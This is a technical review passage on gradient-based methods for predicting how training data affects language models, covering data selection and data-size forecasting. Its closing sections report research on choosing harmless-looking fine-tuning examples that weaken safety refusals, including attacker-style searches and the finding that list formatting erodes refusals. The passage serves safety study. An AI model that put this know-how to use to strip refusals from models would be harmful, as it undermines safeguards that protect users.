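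SimpleLoRIF uses two random matrices to shorten x and δ to 32 numbers each before multiplying them. The products add up to a 32 by 32 table of 1,024 numbers, however large the layer is, and the full gradient never has to be held in memory. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the two random matrices have about 262,000 entries in total, whereas projecting the full gradient to 1,024 numbers would take a random matrix with 17 billion entries.

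A rank-1 factorisation then approximates the 32 by 32 table with two lists, u and v, of 32 numbers each. Each entry in the table is approximated by the product of one number from u and one from v, so a layer takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples at that layer is (u · u′) × (v · v′), where u′ and v′ are the second example's lists. Adding this up over the layers gives the inner product of the compressed gradients.

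Smaller files also make comparison faster. Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. Comparing queries with 233,000 training examples took 211 seconds, and loading gradients took up 96% of that time. Rank-1 storage reduced the total to 11 seconds.

Real gradients are only roughly rank 1, so the factorisation loses information. Li and colleagues tested their scores by retraining a model on many subsets of the data and correlating its outputs with those the scores predicted. The correlation was 0.21 with rank 1 and 0.34 with rank 32, but the rank-32 version took 31 times the storage and also used a more detailed curvature correction. They still recommend rank 1, because a larger projection helped more than a higher rank for the same storage. This reasoning assumes that one uses the saved storage for a larger projection. Reddy and colleagues kept their projection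 at 32 by 32, after finding that its size made little difference in their tests.

They also dropped LoRIF's curvature correction, an approximation to the inverse Hessian, arguing that they only needed a ranking. But a curvature correction can change the ranking, as it did in the previous section's quadratic example. Li and colleagues use a rank correlation, and on GPT-2 small the plain inner product reached only 0.058, compared with 0.312 for a corrected score with a projection of the same size.

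The gap was much smaller on OLMo-3-7B, where the test was to train for one extra step on the top-ranked examples and measure the rise in the probability of the target answer. The probability rose by 0.41% with the plain inner product and 0.55% with the correction. Curvature has less effect over one step than over a whole training run. SimpleLoRIF also divides by the gradients' lengths, unlike the plain inner product, so dropping the correction could hurt it by a different amount.

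### Backpropagating through four blocks

Stopping the backward pass early saves the most computation. A transformer, the type of network used for language models, is a stack of blocks, and backpropagation starts at the top. If one uses only the gradients of the last four blocks, the backward pass can stop after those blocks, although the forward pass still runs through the whole network. The computer also keeps fewer intermediate values in memory, which leaves room for larger batches.

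Reddy and colleagues used a mathematics test to choose the number of blocks. They scored each test problem by its gradient's cosine with the nearest training example, then checked whether the model had learned to solve that problem after training. The scores predicted this with an AUC of 0.65 using two blocks and 0.684 using four, and using six or eight added little.

An AUC of 0.684 is modest. Given one problem that the model newly solved and one that it did not, the score ranks them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method was also built for a different task, finding training examples that weaken safety. The result is a reason to prefer four blocks to two, but it is little evidence of how well four blocks work for safety.

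With four blocks, embedding all 939,343 examples took 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100s, or about eight processor-hours. LESS took about five times as much processor time per gradient. However, LESS ran on A100s, which are older and slower, and it used different examples and a larger model. Llama-2-7B has more than ten times as many weights as Qwen 3 0.6B, the model used with SimpleLoRIF. It is therefore impossible to tell from these two figures how much of the difference is due to SimpleLoRIF itself.

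A large target set also adds computation. Reddy and colleagues had 43,469 unsafe answers to compare with the candidates, or about 41 billion pairs. They grouped the answers into clusters and scored each candidate against the average of each cluster. Because the inner product is linear, each score equals the candidate's average inner product with the cluster's members.

### Selecting layers or projecting the whole gradient

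Gradients from the last blocks take less compute, but they may not be the most informative. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared two ways of shrinking the gradients of a 1.2-billion-weight model: projecting the whole gradient at random, or keeping the exact gradients of a few weight matrices. They had another model paraphrase each of 988 training examples, then tested whether the paraphrase's gradient was closer to the original's than to those of four similarly worded examples.

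| Gradient used | Accuracy, paraphrases | Accuracy, model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Best selected matrices | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

In the harder version, on the right of the table, only the prompt was a paraphrase, and the fine-tuned model wrote a new answer to it. The full gradient did barely better than chance. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly in the paraphrase test, even at 1% of the size, but this means it also has the full gradient's faults. A small selection of matrices did better in both versions, and took about 4 hours of computing compared with more than 900 for the projections.

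The advantage may be smaller in other settings. The algorithm picked the matrices that most improved accuracy on the retrieval task itself, so some of the gain could come from fitting those 988 examples. Recognising a paraphrase is also different from predicting the effects of training. In the harder version of the task, the early and late layers were the most informative and the middle layers the least. This gives some support to using the last four blocks, but it also suggests that the early blocks, which SimpleLoRIF skips, contain useful information.

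### Scoring with a smaller model

Measuring the gradients on a smaller model than the one to be trained also saves computation. The forecast needs only inner products between gradients from the same model, so it doesn't matter that the two models' gradients have different numbers of entries and can't be compared directly. Xia and colleagues state that this method requires the inner products between examples to be roughly equal in the two models. For a ranking, the inner products only need to put the candidates in the same order in both models.

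The condition can fail because a gradient depends on what a model still gets wrong. A large model that already solves an arithmetic problem has almost no gradient on it, while a small model that fails at it may have a large one. Cosine similarity removes this difference in length, but the gradients may also point in different directions.

In a variant called LESS-T, Xia and colleagues selected data using Llama-2-7B's gradients and trained two other models on it. Llama-2-13B averaged 54.0 on the three benchmarks, compared with 53.1 on data selected using its own gradients and 51.1 on random data. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, averaged 59.4 whether the data was selected using Llama-2-7B's gradients or its own, and 57.1 on random data. These results are what one would expect if the condition held, but they are indirect evidence, because examples that help almost any model would produce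 the same pattern.

They tested larger gaps in model size with Pythia, a family of models released for studying the effects of scale. The table gives TyDiQA scores from one run per setting.

| Model trained | Random data | Selected by Pythia-14M | Selected by Pythia-410M | Selected by Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
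| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 |

Xia and colleagues call the 14-million-weight model an effective selector even though it scores zero on the benchmark. However, its gains are small and come from single runs, and the one-billion-weight model was clearly better. None of the Pythia models helped much in selecting data for Llama-2-7B, and two of the three did worse than random selection.

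Training data may affect a model that cannot do a task in the same way as one that can. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small and large language models from scratch on ten different datasets and compared their losses. The ranking of the datasets was generally similar for models with 57 million and 760 million weights, including on two tasks where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. With 40 million weights, the agreement weakened on two question-answering benchmarks, SQuAD and TriviaQA. SQuAD, like TyDiQA, consists of questions about a passage, so Pythia-14M's weak results may have a similar cause.

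These comparisons used training runs rather than gradients, but Khaddaj and colleagues also tested a gradient-based attribution method on image classifiers. They used scores from smaller networks to predict how the largest one would respond to changes in its training data. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was already low, at 0.21, and fell only to 0.19 with networks a thousand times smaller.

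Reddy and colleagues relied on this kind of transfer when they used Qwen 3 0.6B to filter Tulu 3 for models with one to eight billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The filtered data made those models harder to attack. But in their mathematics test, using a smaller scoring model reduced accuracy too much to be worthwhile, and in their experiments with insecure code, the signal did not always transfer between model families. One could test a small scoring model first by computing gradients for a few hundred examples on both it and the target model and checking whether the rankings agree.

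## Does gradient similarity predict what improves a chosen skill?

One way to test a gradient forecast is to use it to choose training data. If the forecast works, a model trained on the highest-scoring candidates should improve more at the target skill than one trained on the same number of random candidates.

Xia and colleagues ran this test with LESS on their pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. The pool included both older language tasks rewritten as instructions and answers that people had written to open-ended requests, and none of it obviously resembled the three benchmarks. The target sets were small, with 285 questions for MMLU (five per subject), 69 for BBH and nine for TyDiQA (one per language). For each benchmark, they selected the top 5% of the pool, about 13,500 examples, and trained three models on it with LoRA. Scores for these selections are averages over three random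 seeds.

| Model | Benchmark | Whole pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 3.6 |
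| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 1.5 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. Four of the nine gains were below 2 points and none reached 4, although Xia and colleagues describe the gains as 2 to 5 points.

The selected 5% also beat the whole pool in five of the nine comparisons, including all three with Mistral-7B. Xia and colleagues suspect that the pool contains examples that are irrelevant or harmful for a particular task. On BBH, though, Mistral-7B also did better with a random 5% than with the whole pool, so part of the selected data's advantage on that benchmark came from training on less of the pool.

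These results support a coarse ranking of examples, in which the top-ranked examples are more useful than the average candidate. But the same procedure raised MMLU scores by 3.7 points for Llama-2-7B and by 0.6 points for Llama-2-13B, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the cosine similarities.

### Similar gradients and similar texts

Comparing gradients takes far more computation than comparing texts, so it has to predict better to be worth using. Xia and colleagues tried three methods that need less computation on Llama-2-7B. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks candidates by the words they share with the target examples. DSIR samples candidates according to their short word sequences. RDS compares hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. Averaged over the three benchmarks, LESS scored 49.3, BM25 46.7, random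 selection 46.0, RDS 42.8 and DSIR 42.5. RDS and DSIR did worse than random selection on every benchmark.

One of their examples suggests why. Given a Bengali question about a passage, BM25 and RDS picked other Bengali examples, one about filling in missing words and one about detecting hate speech. LESS picked an English example that shares no vocabulary with the target but trains the same skill, answering a question from a passage.

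In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) also found little correlation between how similar examples' gradients are and how similar the examples are in meaning. They used gradients to sort mixed training data into clusters, trained a separate LoRA adapter on each cluster, and reported higher accuracy than with other clustering methods.

The comparison with RDS was a somewhat weak test of hidden states, because Xia and colleagues used only those of the last token. Nayak and colleagues describe a fuller version, RDS+, from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues' *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025). RDS+ averages the hidden states of all the tokens in an example, giving later tokens more weight. Ivison and colleagues used it to select 10,000 examples from Tulu 2, a newer and broader pool. LESS ranks candidates by their best score, but Ivison and colleagues cycled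 through the target examples, picking the closest remaining candidate for each, until they had enough. Because the pool, the similarity measure and the selection rule all differed, nobody could tell from the published results which of them mattered.

### Testing the whole ranking

Nayak and colleagues tried to separate these factors. In their ten-group experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. This also tests more of the ranking than LESS's own experiments, which only compare the top 5% with a random sample. The pool had about 198,000 examples from Tulu 2. The target sets had 8 to 81 examples each and came from BBH, TyDiQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Codex (programming problems).

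They grouped the pool by distance from the target set, measured with LESS gradients, RDS+ or sentence embeddings. Only gradient distance consistently predicted the loss on the target set after training, and training on the closest group by this measure gave the lowest loss on all five tasks. Distance by the other two measures had little relation to the loss. The most distant group even gave the lowest loss on BBH with RDS+ and on MMLU-Pro with embeddings.

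This is better evidence for forecasting than beating random selection. Ranking the ten groups by gradient distance before training would have roughly predicted the order of the resulting losses and, on four of the five tasks, the order of the task scores.

Nayak and colleagues also split the closest group into ten smaller groups and trained on 500 examples from each. Gradient distance still predicted the loss, but the task scores barely differed. Gradients can therefore separate relevant data from irrelevant data, but sorting the relevant data further does little to improve task scores.

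A forecast can also rank its own selections well and still do worse than a method that needs less compute, as LESS did against sentence embeddings in the closest group on four of the five tasks. Example length may be part of the reason. Nayak and colleagues selected 10,000 examples with each method, and LESS picked shorter ones than RDS+ or embeddings did. They suspect that the longer examples help those two methods keep up when many examples are selected. Longer examples also contain more text to learn from, so the same number of examples doesn't give every method the same amount of training data.

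### Larger budgets, newer models and another pool

Nayak and colleagues then varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000, using Ivison and colleagues' selection rule throughout. LESS gradients gave the lowest target loss on all five tasks and the best scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ scored best on GSM8K. Random selection did poorly with few examples but improved with more, until it matched or beat many of the selection methods.

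Careful selection matters less at large budgets, probably because the close examples run out. GSM8K has eight target examples, so a budget of 500 includes roughly the 60 closest candidates for each, while a budget of 10,000 includes 1,250. The lower-ranked candidates have much less in common with the target example. The loss on the target set sometimes rose as the budget grew, as one would expect if the added examples were less relevant.

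Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the best possible selection can gain over a random one. Its leading term shrinks in proportion to

B^(−1/d)

where B is the number of selected examples and d is the dimension of the space in which one measures distances. LESS gradients have 8,192 dimensions after projection, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples shrinks this term by only 0.04%. The theorem therefore can't explain how quickly random selection caught up, unless the gradients really vary in far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues think possible. The proof also assumes a loss with a single minimum, and language models don't have one.

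The selection rule also mattered. With the gradients held fixed, LESS's original rule did worst on three of the five tasks, possibly because it chose examples close to only some of the target examples. Selecting for each target example in turn worked best at small budgets. At larger budgets, rules based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods between places at the lowest total cost, did better. These rules give each target example a quantity to distribute among the candidates, penalize sending it to distant ones, and select the candidates that receive the most. The same gradient scores can therefore produce better or worse training data depending on the selection rule, which makes the scores themselves harder to judge.

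The results held up only partly on newer models. Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, and gradient distance still predicted the target loss on all of them. It predicted the BBH and Codex scores less well on SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which were pretrained on very large amounts of text. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored higher without fine-tuning. Either the model had already learned what was in the pool or, as Nayak and colleagues suggest, its pretraining data included benchmark questions.

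The Qwen3 result is a problem for anyone planning a training run, because a ranking puts some candidates at the top even if none of them would help. Deciding whether fine-tuning is worthwhile also requires predicting how the trained model will compare with the untrained one, and neither LESS nor the distance ranking does this.

Changing the pool changed which method was best. With 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent dataset that includes more mathematics, code and synthetic instructions, gradient distance still predicted the loss. But RDS+ and embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, and LESS was consistently ahead only on TyDiQA. Random selection was again competitive at large budgets. Nayak and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the pool, since selection matters less when most of the candidates are good.

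Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that LESS works mainly by predicting how a particular model will respond to each example. They computed gradients on much smaller models and used them to select data for Llama 2 7B. At larger budgets, the small models' gradients gave better results than Llama 2 7B's own on three of the five tasks. Some of these models had only 135 million weights, about a fiftieth as many. If LESS relied mainly on model-specific predictions, Llama 2 7B's own gradients should have been the best guide. As with LESS-T, much of the benefit may come from examples that would help almost any model. The choice of small model still mattered, since Pythia-160M did no better than random selection on several tasks.

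### Choosing data for several skills at once

A LESS score covers only the skill in the target set. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LESS scored highly on the tasks it targeted, while the paper's own method also performed well on other tasks. The target set can include several skills, but then the scores for different skills have to be comparable.

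Dai and colleagues found that LESS picked too many examples for MMLU, for the reason explained earlier. They measured how much this hurt performance by training Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on selections from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. The table gives the average score over seven benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and following instructions. BIDS is their proposed remedy.

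| Share selected | Llama-3-8B, random | Llama-3-8B, LESS | Llama-3-8B, BIDS | Mistral-7B, random | Mistral-7B, LESS | Mistral-7B, BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 42.6 |

With Llama-3-8B, LESS fell behind random selection once the budget reached 10%. It improved instruction-following at every budget but lost two to three points on BBH. With Mistral-7B, LESS stayed slightly ahead of random selection.

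After rescaling the scores as described earlier, BIDS builds the training set one example at a time. At each step, it adds the candidate whose score on any one target most exceeds the average score on that target among the examples already selected.

Suppose there are two target examples, and the examples selected so far average 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Candidate A scores 1.2 and 0.1, and candidate B scores 0.5 and 0.6. LESS would prefer A because its best score is higher. BIDS picks B because it exceeds the current average by 0.5 on the underrepresented second target, while A exceeds it by only 0.3 on the first.

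BIDS beat random selection at every budget on both models, though by no more than 1.5 points. Dai and colleagues also compared it with training on the whole dataset. After four epochs, Llama-3-8B averaged 47.1 when trained on the 15% that BIDS selected and 46.7 when trained on everything. The differences on individual benchmarks were much larger. Training on everything was about five points better on each of the two mathematics benchmarks, while the BIDS selection was about five points better on BBH and on following instructions.

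As Dai and colleagues added the two parts of BIDS, the average influence scores of the selected data generally fell, but the trained models improved. The likely reason is redundancy among the highest-scoring examples. This is further evidence against comparing datasets by their average score.

Nayak and colleagues had less trouble selecting data for several skills at once. They combined the target sets for all five of their tasks, selected data for Llama 3.2 3B, and got results close to those from selecting for one task at a time. A selection rule that picks data for each target example in turn may already prevent one skill from dominating the selection.

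*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) addresses redundancy with a submodular objective, which counts an example for less when the selection already contains similar ones. Like LESS, it takes its gradients from a warmup run, but it gives more weight to the early checkpoints, where gradients are larger.

### Forecasting how many examples a task needs

People who pay for training data often want to know how much they need. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to predict this from gradients. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using seven dataset sizes between 50 and 5,000 examples. Performance on some tasks improved with just 50 examples, but on others it hardly improved until the model had many more.

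To compare the tasks, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is human-level performance, or the model's best score if that was higher. They then plotted accuracy against the number of examples on a logarithmic scale and took the area under the curve, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They call this area the task's data efficiency. It is close to 1 if a few examples are enough and close to 0 if the model improves only near the end. (It is unrelated to the AUC mentioned earlier.)

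Their predictor, CoS-Low, compares the task's examples with one another, so it needs no separate target set. One computes it as follows:

1. Run the untrained model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples of the task and find the 10% on which it is least confident.
2. Pick 32 of these at random and have people label them.
3. Compute the gradient of each on LoRA weights, without training.
4. Take the cosine for every pair, 496 in all, and find the median.

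The one-step formula suggests why this might work. If the gradients are similar, a few examples may be enough because training on each one also helps with the others, whereas the model needs many examples if the gradients are unrelated. Je and Raffel took the idea from research on models that learn several tasks at once, where conflicting gradients slow training down. They don't have a theory of why low-confidence examples are the most informative.

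A median cosine is not yet a forecast of data efficiency. Je and Raffel convert it with a straight line fitted to other tasks, which for Llama 3.1 8B is roughly

data efficiency ≈ 0.31 + 0.545 × CoS-Low

Je and Raffel tested the method by leaving out each task in turn, fitting the line to the other 29, and predicting the data efficiency of the task left out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.086 on average. The paper reports this as an 8.6% error, which is a percentage of the full scale, not of the number of examples.

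| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Assuming no improvement before 5,000 examples | 0.391 |
| Model's confidence | 0.133 |
| Size of the gradients | 0.130 |
| Median cosine, random examples | 0.124 |
| Median cosine, low-confidence examples (CoS-Low) | 0.086 |

The error of 0.391 is a very weak baseline, since few tasks behave that way. A better baseline would be the error from guessing the average data efficiency of the other tasks. Je and Raffel don't report that error, but the predictors in the middle three rows probably did little better, because they had no statistically significant relationship with data efficiency. CoS-Low's error was about a third lower than those predictors' errors. Its rank correlation with data efficiency was 0.675, so its predictions are useful but far from exact.

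To turn the prediction into a number of examples, Je and Raffel assume that the accuracy curve has the form

accuracy = xᵖ, with p = (1 − data efficiency) ÷ data efficiency

where x is the position on the logarithmic scale, from 0 at the start to 1 at 5,000 examples. This choice of p gives the curve the predicted area. If the scale starts at one example, a task with a data efficiency of 0.75 reaches 90% of the possible improvement with about 500 examples, one with 0.5 needs about 2,100, and one with 0.25 about 3,700. An error of 0.086 in either direction would move the middle estimate to about 1,500 or 2,700.

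Even a rough estimate like this can save work. If the goal is 90% of the possible improvement, someone who labels 5,000 examples at the start labels about 2,600 more than needed, on average. Someone who starts with 50 and adds more after each run that falls short needs five extra training runs. With CoS-Low, the average was about 700 unnecessary labels and one extra run.

The method forecasts the sizes of the effects rather than their order, without a training run on the task being predicted. But it relies on finished runs on other tasks as well as on gradients, much like the predictor that Luo and colleagues fitted to earlier runs. The line also has to be refitted for each model. CoS-Low was also the best of the predictors on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but with different coefficients, and repeating the full calibration for a new model would take 210 fine-tuning runs (30 tasks with seven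 amounts of data each). That makes sense for a company that repeatedly fine-tunes the same model, but not for someone with a single task.

The reported error may be too low because of how the examples were chosen. Je and Raffel tried several cutoffs for low confidence and found that the lowest 10% worked best on the same 30 tasks they used to report the error. Their results on ten further tasks, including text generation, are a fairer test. With the line fitted to the original 30 tasks, the average error rose to 0.109, though the rank correlation was slightly higher, at 0.727. Part of the increase in error may come from the generation tasks, which they scored by a different measure.

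The method also depends on knowing how good the model can become. Cosines between gradients may show how quickly a model will approach that limit, but Je and Raffel had to assume what the limit was. On MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, the model remained below about 75% of human-level performance even after 10,000 examples, and the predicted data sizes were less accurate.

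## Can it tell which harmless-looking examples weaken refusals?

Researchers can also use gradient scores to look for training data that makes a model worse. If the target set consists of answers to harmful requests, the highest-scoring candidates should weaken a model's refusals the most, whether or not they look harmful.

Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly can do this kind of damage. They had GPT-4 judge each model's replies to harmful requests before and after one epoch of training. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. A score computed only from the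 data and the starting weights cannot reflect these effects of the training settings.

Qi and colleagues also warned that an attacker might search ordinary datasets for the most damaging examples. Luxi He and colleagues ran such a search to find out whether a small part of the data caused the damage.

### Choosing 100 examples from ordinary data

The researchers started from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets and used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and refusals. For each remaining example, they computed the gradient on Llama-2-7B-Chat before any fine-tuning and compared it with the average gradients of two small sets of reference examples, called anchor sets. One set paired harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other paired the same requests with refusals. An example scores highly if its gradient is similar to the first average and dissimilar to the second.

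They also tried a representation-based method, which compares the model's hidden state at the last token of each example with its hidden states on the harmful answers. This takes much less computation, but a hidden state describes how the model processes a text, not how training on it would change the model.

The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs. It counts only replies that GPT-3.5 gave the highest grade for harmfulness.

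| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 examples chosen by representations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The model had an ASR of 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. Training on 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples chosen by gradients therefore weakened refusals about as much, and more than training on all of Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples. The forecast was good for examples at the top of the ranking.

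The paper's best-known result is that fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples can raise the ASR above 70%. Those examples were selected using representations, although Reddy and colleagues later attributed the result to gradients. On Alpaca, the two methods did about equally well. Representations led by 4.5 points, which is less than the gradient result's standard deviation of 5.5 points, and gradients led slightly, 95.8% to 94.6%, when every reply without a stock refusal phrase was counted as a success. On Dolly, gradients did much better, but with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on the same Dolly selections, the methods again scored about the same, with 64.3% for gradients and 63.1% for representations.

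### Why similarity to harmful answers was not enough

If a score correctly ranks examples by how much they weaken refusals, the lowest-scoring examples should weaken them least. He and colleagues tested this by also training on the 100 lowest-scoring examples, both for the score described above and for a simpler one that measures only similarity to harmful answers.

| Dataset | Score | Top 100 | Bottom 100 |
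|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Similarity to harmful answers | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | The same, minus similarity to refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Similarity to harmful answers | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | The same, minus similarity to refusals | 53.3% | 17.5% |

On Alpaca, the simpler score failed to separate the most damaging examples from the least damaging. A researcher who tested only the top 100 would have missed this, because their result of 46.6% was far above the 13.0% for random examples. On Dolly, the simpler score got the order backwards, and its top 100 did less damage than a random sample.

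Subtracting the similarity to refusals fixed the order on both datasets. The algebra suggests why. Because the inner product is linear, the two-sided score is a single inner product with the difference between the anchors:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩ = ⟨g(z), g_harm − g_safe⟩

Here g(z) is the candidate's gradient, scaled to remove the effect of its length, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the harmful answers and the refusals. Both anchor sets use the same requests, so whatever their gradients have in common cancels out.

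Suppose the weights have two directions, and g_harm is (10, 1) while g_safe is (10, −1), so the anchors agree on the first direction and disagree on the second. A candidate with gradient (1, −1) has an inner product of 9 with the harmful anchor, so the simpler score ranks it high. But its inner product with the refusal anchor is 11, so training on it should make refusals more likely relative to harmful answers. A candidate with gradient (−1, 1) has inner products of −9 and −11. The simpler score ranks it near the bottom, although training on it should raise the loss on refusals more than on harmful answers, making the model more likely to comply.

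He et al. say only that some confounding factor may distort the simpler score. If the shared part of the gradients is that factor, most of the similarity between an ordinary example and a harmful answer is unrelated to harm and might come from the chat format, the style of the answers or the subject of the requests. Whether a model refuses depends on how probable a harmful answer is compared with a refusal, but the loss on harmful answers measures only the probability of the harmful answer.

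This also matters for gradient scores that target useful skills, which usually have no second anchor to subtract. On Alpaca, the simpler score from He and colleagues would have passed the same comparison with random data that LESS passed, so the ten-group experiment by Nayak and colleagues is more reassuring than that comparison.

The two-sided score has weaknesses too. On Dolly, its bottom 100 examples gave a higher ASR than random examples (17.5% compared with 8.2%), though the standard deviation was 12 points. The results also depend on the anchors. With harmful answers from a different category as anchors, the top 100 still gave a higher ASR than the bottom 100, but the figures were only 40.2% and 11.1%. The score can therefore still be used to compare examples, but not to predict the ASR.

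The design may also have benefited from hindsight, since He et al. introduced the subtraction to correct the simpler score's failures, which they report on the same two datasets. Their experiment with the GSM8K mathematics problems may be a cleaner test. The top 100 problems by gradient score gave an ASR of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for random problems and 19.4% for the bottom 100. Ranking by representations reversed the order, with 18.3% for the top 100 and 47.3% for the bottom 100. The best argument for gradients is therefore that the two-sided score ranked the top above the bottom on all three datasets, while representations failed to do so on one.

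In this small experiment, the most damaging GSM8K problems were not much more useful for learning mathematics than the least damaging ones. Accuracy on test problems was 18.4% before fine-tuning. It rose to 21.0% after training on either the top selection by gradient ranking or the random selection, and to 19.2% after training on the bottom selection.

The ranking also worked on other models, though the effect was smaller. The table shows the ASR after training each model on the 100 Alpaca examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat's gradients.

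| Model trained | Random examples | Chosen examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 66.5% | 53.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 61.8% | 33.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 43.3% | 17.4 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 48.8% | 14.6 |

The chosen examples did more damage than random ones to all four chat models, so part of what the score measures must be common to different models. But the difference for Gemma was only about a quarter of the difference for the model used to compute the gradients.

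### Lists, bullet points and mathematics

The top-ranked examples contain nothing a person would call harmful. They include requests for five activities for children, the names of some planets, and the sum of two numbers. With one set of harmful anchors, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list, and many others asked for several steps or items. With another set, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions. In Dolly, about half of the top answers began in a list format. When Alpaca was ranked by representations, the top examples were all lists or bullet points.

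He and colleagues then tested whether the format itself was responsible. Fine-tuning on a hundred list examples picked at random from Alpaca gave an ASR of 39.4%, and a hundred mathematics examples gave 56.3%. They also rewrote the answers in ordinary random examples as lists, which raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the questions were the same and the answers differed mainly in layout.

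The rewriting experiment is good evidence that format can weaken refusals. It also makes the gradient method look less necessary, because changing the layout of random examples had about four fifths of the effect of selecting examples by gradient. A simple rule that flags numbered lists might catch much of the risky data in Alpaca. However, the role of lists first became apparent from the gradient rankings.

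This is probably because refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. He et al. suggest that training on lists makes a model more likely to open with "1." than with "I'm sorry". They also found gradients more informative when they computed the loss on only the opening of each answer. This fits the earlier example, in which the harmful answer began with "Sure".

The cosines are tiny. The average similarity to harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K problems and −0.04 for random examples. The two riskier groups, lists and GSM8K problems, had positive averages, as the theory predicts. But lists had five times the average cosine of GSM8K problems and did about the same damage, with an ASR of 39.4% compared with 41.0%.

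### Finding risky examples without harmful anchors

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for damaging examples without using any harmful answers or refusals. They relied on self-influence, a score that Pruthi and colleagues had used to find mislabelled images. An example's self-influence is the inner product of its gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared length. It measures how strongly the example would move the weights, regardless of direction.

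They reasoned that safety training leaves a model in a region where it behaves well on typical data. Unusual examples have large gradients and might move the model out of that region, even if their content is harmless.

At first, more than 90% of the 100 top-scoring examples had very short answers, the same length bias that Xia and colleagues found in LESS. Training on these examples weakened refusals but also made the model reply in a word or two, so its harmful replies contained little detail. Guan and colleagues then adjusted the score to favour longer answers and compared it with the two-sided score. For each score, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples and had a GPT-4 model grade its replies to 330 harmful requests from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very harmful).

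| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 examples chosen by the two-sided score | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 examples chosen by adjusted self-influence | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |

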